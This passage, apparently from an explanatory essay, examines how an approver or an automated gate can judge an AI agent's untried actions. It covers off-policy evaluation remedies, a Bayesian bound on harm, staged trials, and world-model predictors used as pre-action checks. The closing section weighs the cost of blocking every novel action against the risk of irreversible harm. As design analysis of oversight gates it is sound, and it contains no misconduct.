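- Extrapolating the rewards fills the gaps, either with the lowest possible reward or with a regression's prediction. The lowest reward is safe but discourages nearly all new actions. The regression is only as good as its assumed shape.
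- Restricting the policies lets the system take unsupported actions, but in no more than a share κ of its decisions.

The approver can check the last limit without a list of the unsupported actions. She averages the weights π(a | x)/π₀(a | x) over the logged decisions, where π is the new policy and π₀ the logging policy. On average, this equals 1 minus the share of unsupported choices. A rule that picks 240 minutes in one block out of twenty and 60 in the rest has an average weight of about 0.95. If κ is 5%, the unknown failures can add at most 5 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

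Sachdeva and colleagues tested the remedies on image labelling and credit-card data, using logs that left out more and more actions. Restricting the actions did poorly, perhaps because it often removed the best ones. Restricting the policies did well on both data sets, as did a doubly robust method that relies on a regression. When the researchers withheld some input features from the regression, the methods that used it got much worse, while policy restriction was unaffected. Sachdeva and colleagues recommend policy restriction, especially when the outcome model may be wrong. Khan and colleagues object that these remedies either exclude some policies or rely on a correct outcome model, so they don't help evaluate a particular excluded policy.

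### Substituting the nearest supported action

An approver can also propose an alternative. Bao and Schomaker's method replaces each unsupported action with the closest supported one, and they call the result the "most feasible" intervention. If the records support lifetimes up to 40 minutes under low load and up to 60 under high load, a 50-minute target becomes 40 minutes under low load and stays at 50 under high load. If the target is supported in every case, the method gives its ordinary effect.

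This method is meant to stay close to the original question, and for a target of 50 minutes it does. For a target of 240 minutes, it substitutes 40 minutes under low load and 60 under high load. A target of 480 minutes or a whole week gives the same settings, so the forecast is the same for every target beyond 60 minutes, however tokens with longer lifetimes actually behave. An approver who takes the forecast for 240 minutes as the failure rate at that lifetime would conclude that long lifetimes are harmless. The forecast is sound if she approves the substitute settings instead, but she then gives up any benefit 240 minutes would have had over them.

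### Bounding the harm over plausible theories

The decision at the start of this section had two possible worlds. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) considers a longer list of theories, each of which assigns a probability to every outcome, including harm. A Bayesian predictor weighs them as the approver weighed worlds A and B. The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every point in time:

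P(harm | true theory) ≤ maxᵢ [ P(theory i | data) · P(harm | theory i) ] / (δ · P(true theory))

where P(true theory) is its prior probability. The proof rests on the fact that data rarely mislead a Bayesian badly about the truth. The chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. The true theory's own term is therefore a valid limit on the harm, and the maximum over all theories can only be larger.

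Given the logs, the probabilities are 70% for world A and 30% for world B. Harm means that more than 10% of requests fail, which is certain in B and doesn't happen in A. With δ = 10%, the bound is 0.3/(0.1 × 0.7), or 4.3, if A is true, and 10 if B is true. Both values exceed 1, the maximum for any probability, so the bound is uninformative.

A related result is more useful to the approver, who can keep the set of theories that pass a plausibility cut-off α and judge the action by the worst outcome any of them predicts. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior, the set contains the true theory at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. World B stays in her set however long the logs get, so she refuses 240 minutes until the configuration file rules B out.

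This method is reliable only if the true theory is on the list. If the approver considers only straight lines, none of those that fit the logs predicts more than about 5% failures at 240 minutes, so she approves the change. In world B, 40% of requests then fail. The true theory had a prior of zero, so the bound requires dividing by zero, and only a negative cut-off α would have kept the theory in the set. She can add more theories, but a far-fetched one has a tiny prior and stays in the set only if α is tiny too. A tiny α also lets in many other unlikely theories, and for almost any action one of them predicts harm.

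### Trying the action at small scale

Jin and colleagues note that online reinforcement learning, where the agent is free to experiment, adds this margin to the forecast instead of subtracting it. This makes the agent try uncertain actions and record what happens. The approver can experiment in a limited way by allowing 240 minutes for 1% of traffic.

Suppose the trial costs 1 unit to set up, loses 1% of 200 in world B, and shows which world she is in. She then rolls out the change only if she is in world A.

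| Choice | Value in world A | Value in world B | Average if p = 1% | Average if p = 5% | Average if p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approve for all traffic | 10 | −200 | 7.9 | −0.5 | −53 |
| Trial on 1% of traffic, then decide | 9 | −3 | 8.9 | 8.4 | 5.4 |

The trial beats full approval whenever p is above about 0.5%, and beats refusal whenever p is below 75%, so the approver no longer needs a precise value of p, which she couldn't get from the logs. She also doesn't need much traffic. Among 100 requests from different users, about 2 fail in world A and about 40 in world B, so with a threshold of 15 failures, the chance of confusing the two is below one in a million.

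The trial has to last long enough for tokens to expire under the new lifetime, though. If that lifetime applies only to tokens cached after the change, none of them expires in the first two hours, so a one-hour trial would give the same result in both worlds. The trial should also cover both low and high load, or one cell of the table will stay empty.

A small trial can also miss effects of scale. If the cache has room for only 100,000 tokens, as in the earlier example, it holds about 62,000 when 1% of users are on the 240-minute setting but overflows when all of them are. If the cache then dropped the oldest tokens, the service would fail less often than the trial predicted, and if it crashed, the crash would not have shown up in the trial. Raising the share of users in steps, from 1% to 10% to 50%, would expose such problems before they affected everyone.

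Sometimes even a small trial is unacceptable. Khan and colleagues point out that choosing among all actions at random would provide data on every action, but can be unethical or too expensive when the stakes are high.

### Predictors as gates

Some AI agents already use a predictor to check an action before they execute it. For example, the online-shop agents simulated a purchase before making it. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text world models, lists planning and verification among their uses while an agent is working.

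Such a gate's decision depends entirely on the forecast. A gate that allowed any change with a predicted failure rate below 10% would approve 240 minutes if it used the straight line (4.9%) or the decision tree (2%), but refuse it if it used the spline that keeps curving (13.2%). In the survey's formal definition, a text world model takes a state and an action and returns a description of the next state. That description doesn't show how well the training records cover the action, so a designer who wants the gate to report this has to add a separate signal. It's unclear whether any agent system in use has one.

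The training data can make such a signal harder to build. According to the survey, some developers collect records from real environments, including one set of 1.06 million web sessions. Others have a language model simulate the user, the agent and the environment, and one project produced more than 90,000 entirely artificial transitions this way. A detector that compared a proposed action with those transitions could classify it as well supported even if nobody had ever taken it.

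The survey also covers another kind of gate, in which a language model writes a program that computes the next state. Such a program can handle an untried value if it contains the right rule. For example, a program that compares the cache lifetime with the token's expiry time would catch the problem at 240 minutes if it were given this server's expiry time.

### The cost of blocking new actions

New proposals are much of the reason to use an AI agent, and a gate that blocks every unsupported action limits the agent to what operators have already done. MOPO's running robots did better than anything in their records because they were allowed to try actions outside those records. Suppose the agent proposes 100 unsupported changes with the payoffs above, each with a 5% chance of being harmful. Refusing them all gains nothing, while a small trial of each gains about 840 units in total on average.

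That figure depends on the loss shrinking with the size of the trial. If the harmful outcome is a leaked password file or a deleted database, a trial on 1% of traffic may lose the full 200. The trial is then one unit worse than approving the change outright, and at a 5% chance of harm refusing is better. So an approver can be more willing to approve changes she can contain and undo, but should hold the others until somebody has evidence about the mechanism.

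She also has to predict whether she can undo a change, although this is often easier than predicting the change's effects. Operators have set the cache lifetime back to 60 minutes many times, so there are records of the undo even though the action is untried. But in those cases the lifetime was always shorter than 240 minutes. In world B, setting it back to 60 doesn't remove the tokens that the service has already cached for 240, so requests would go on failing for up to four hours unless the operators also emptied the cache.
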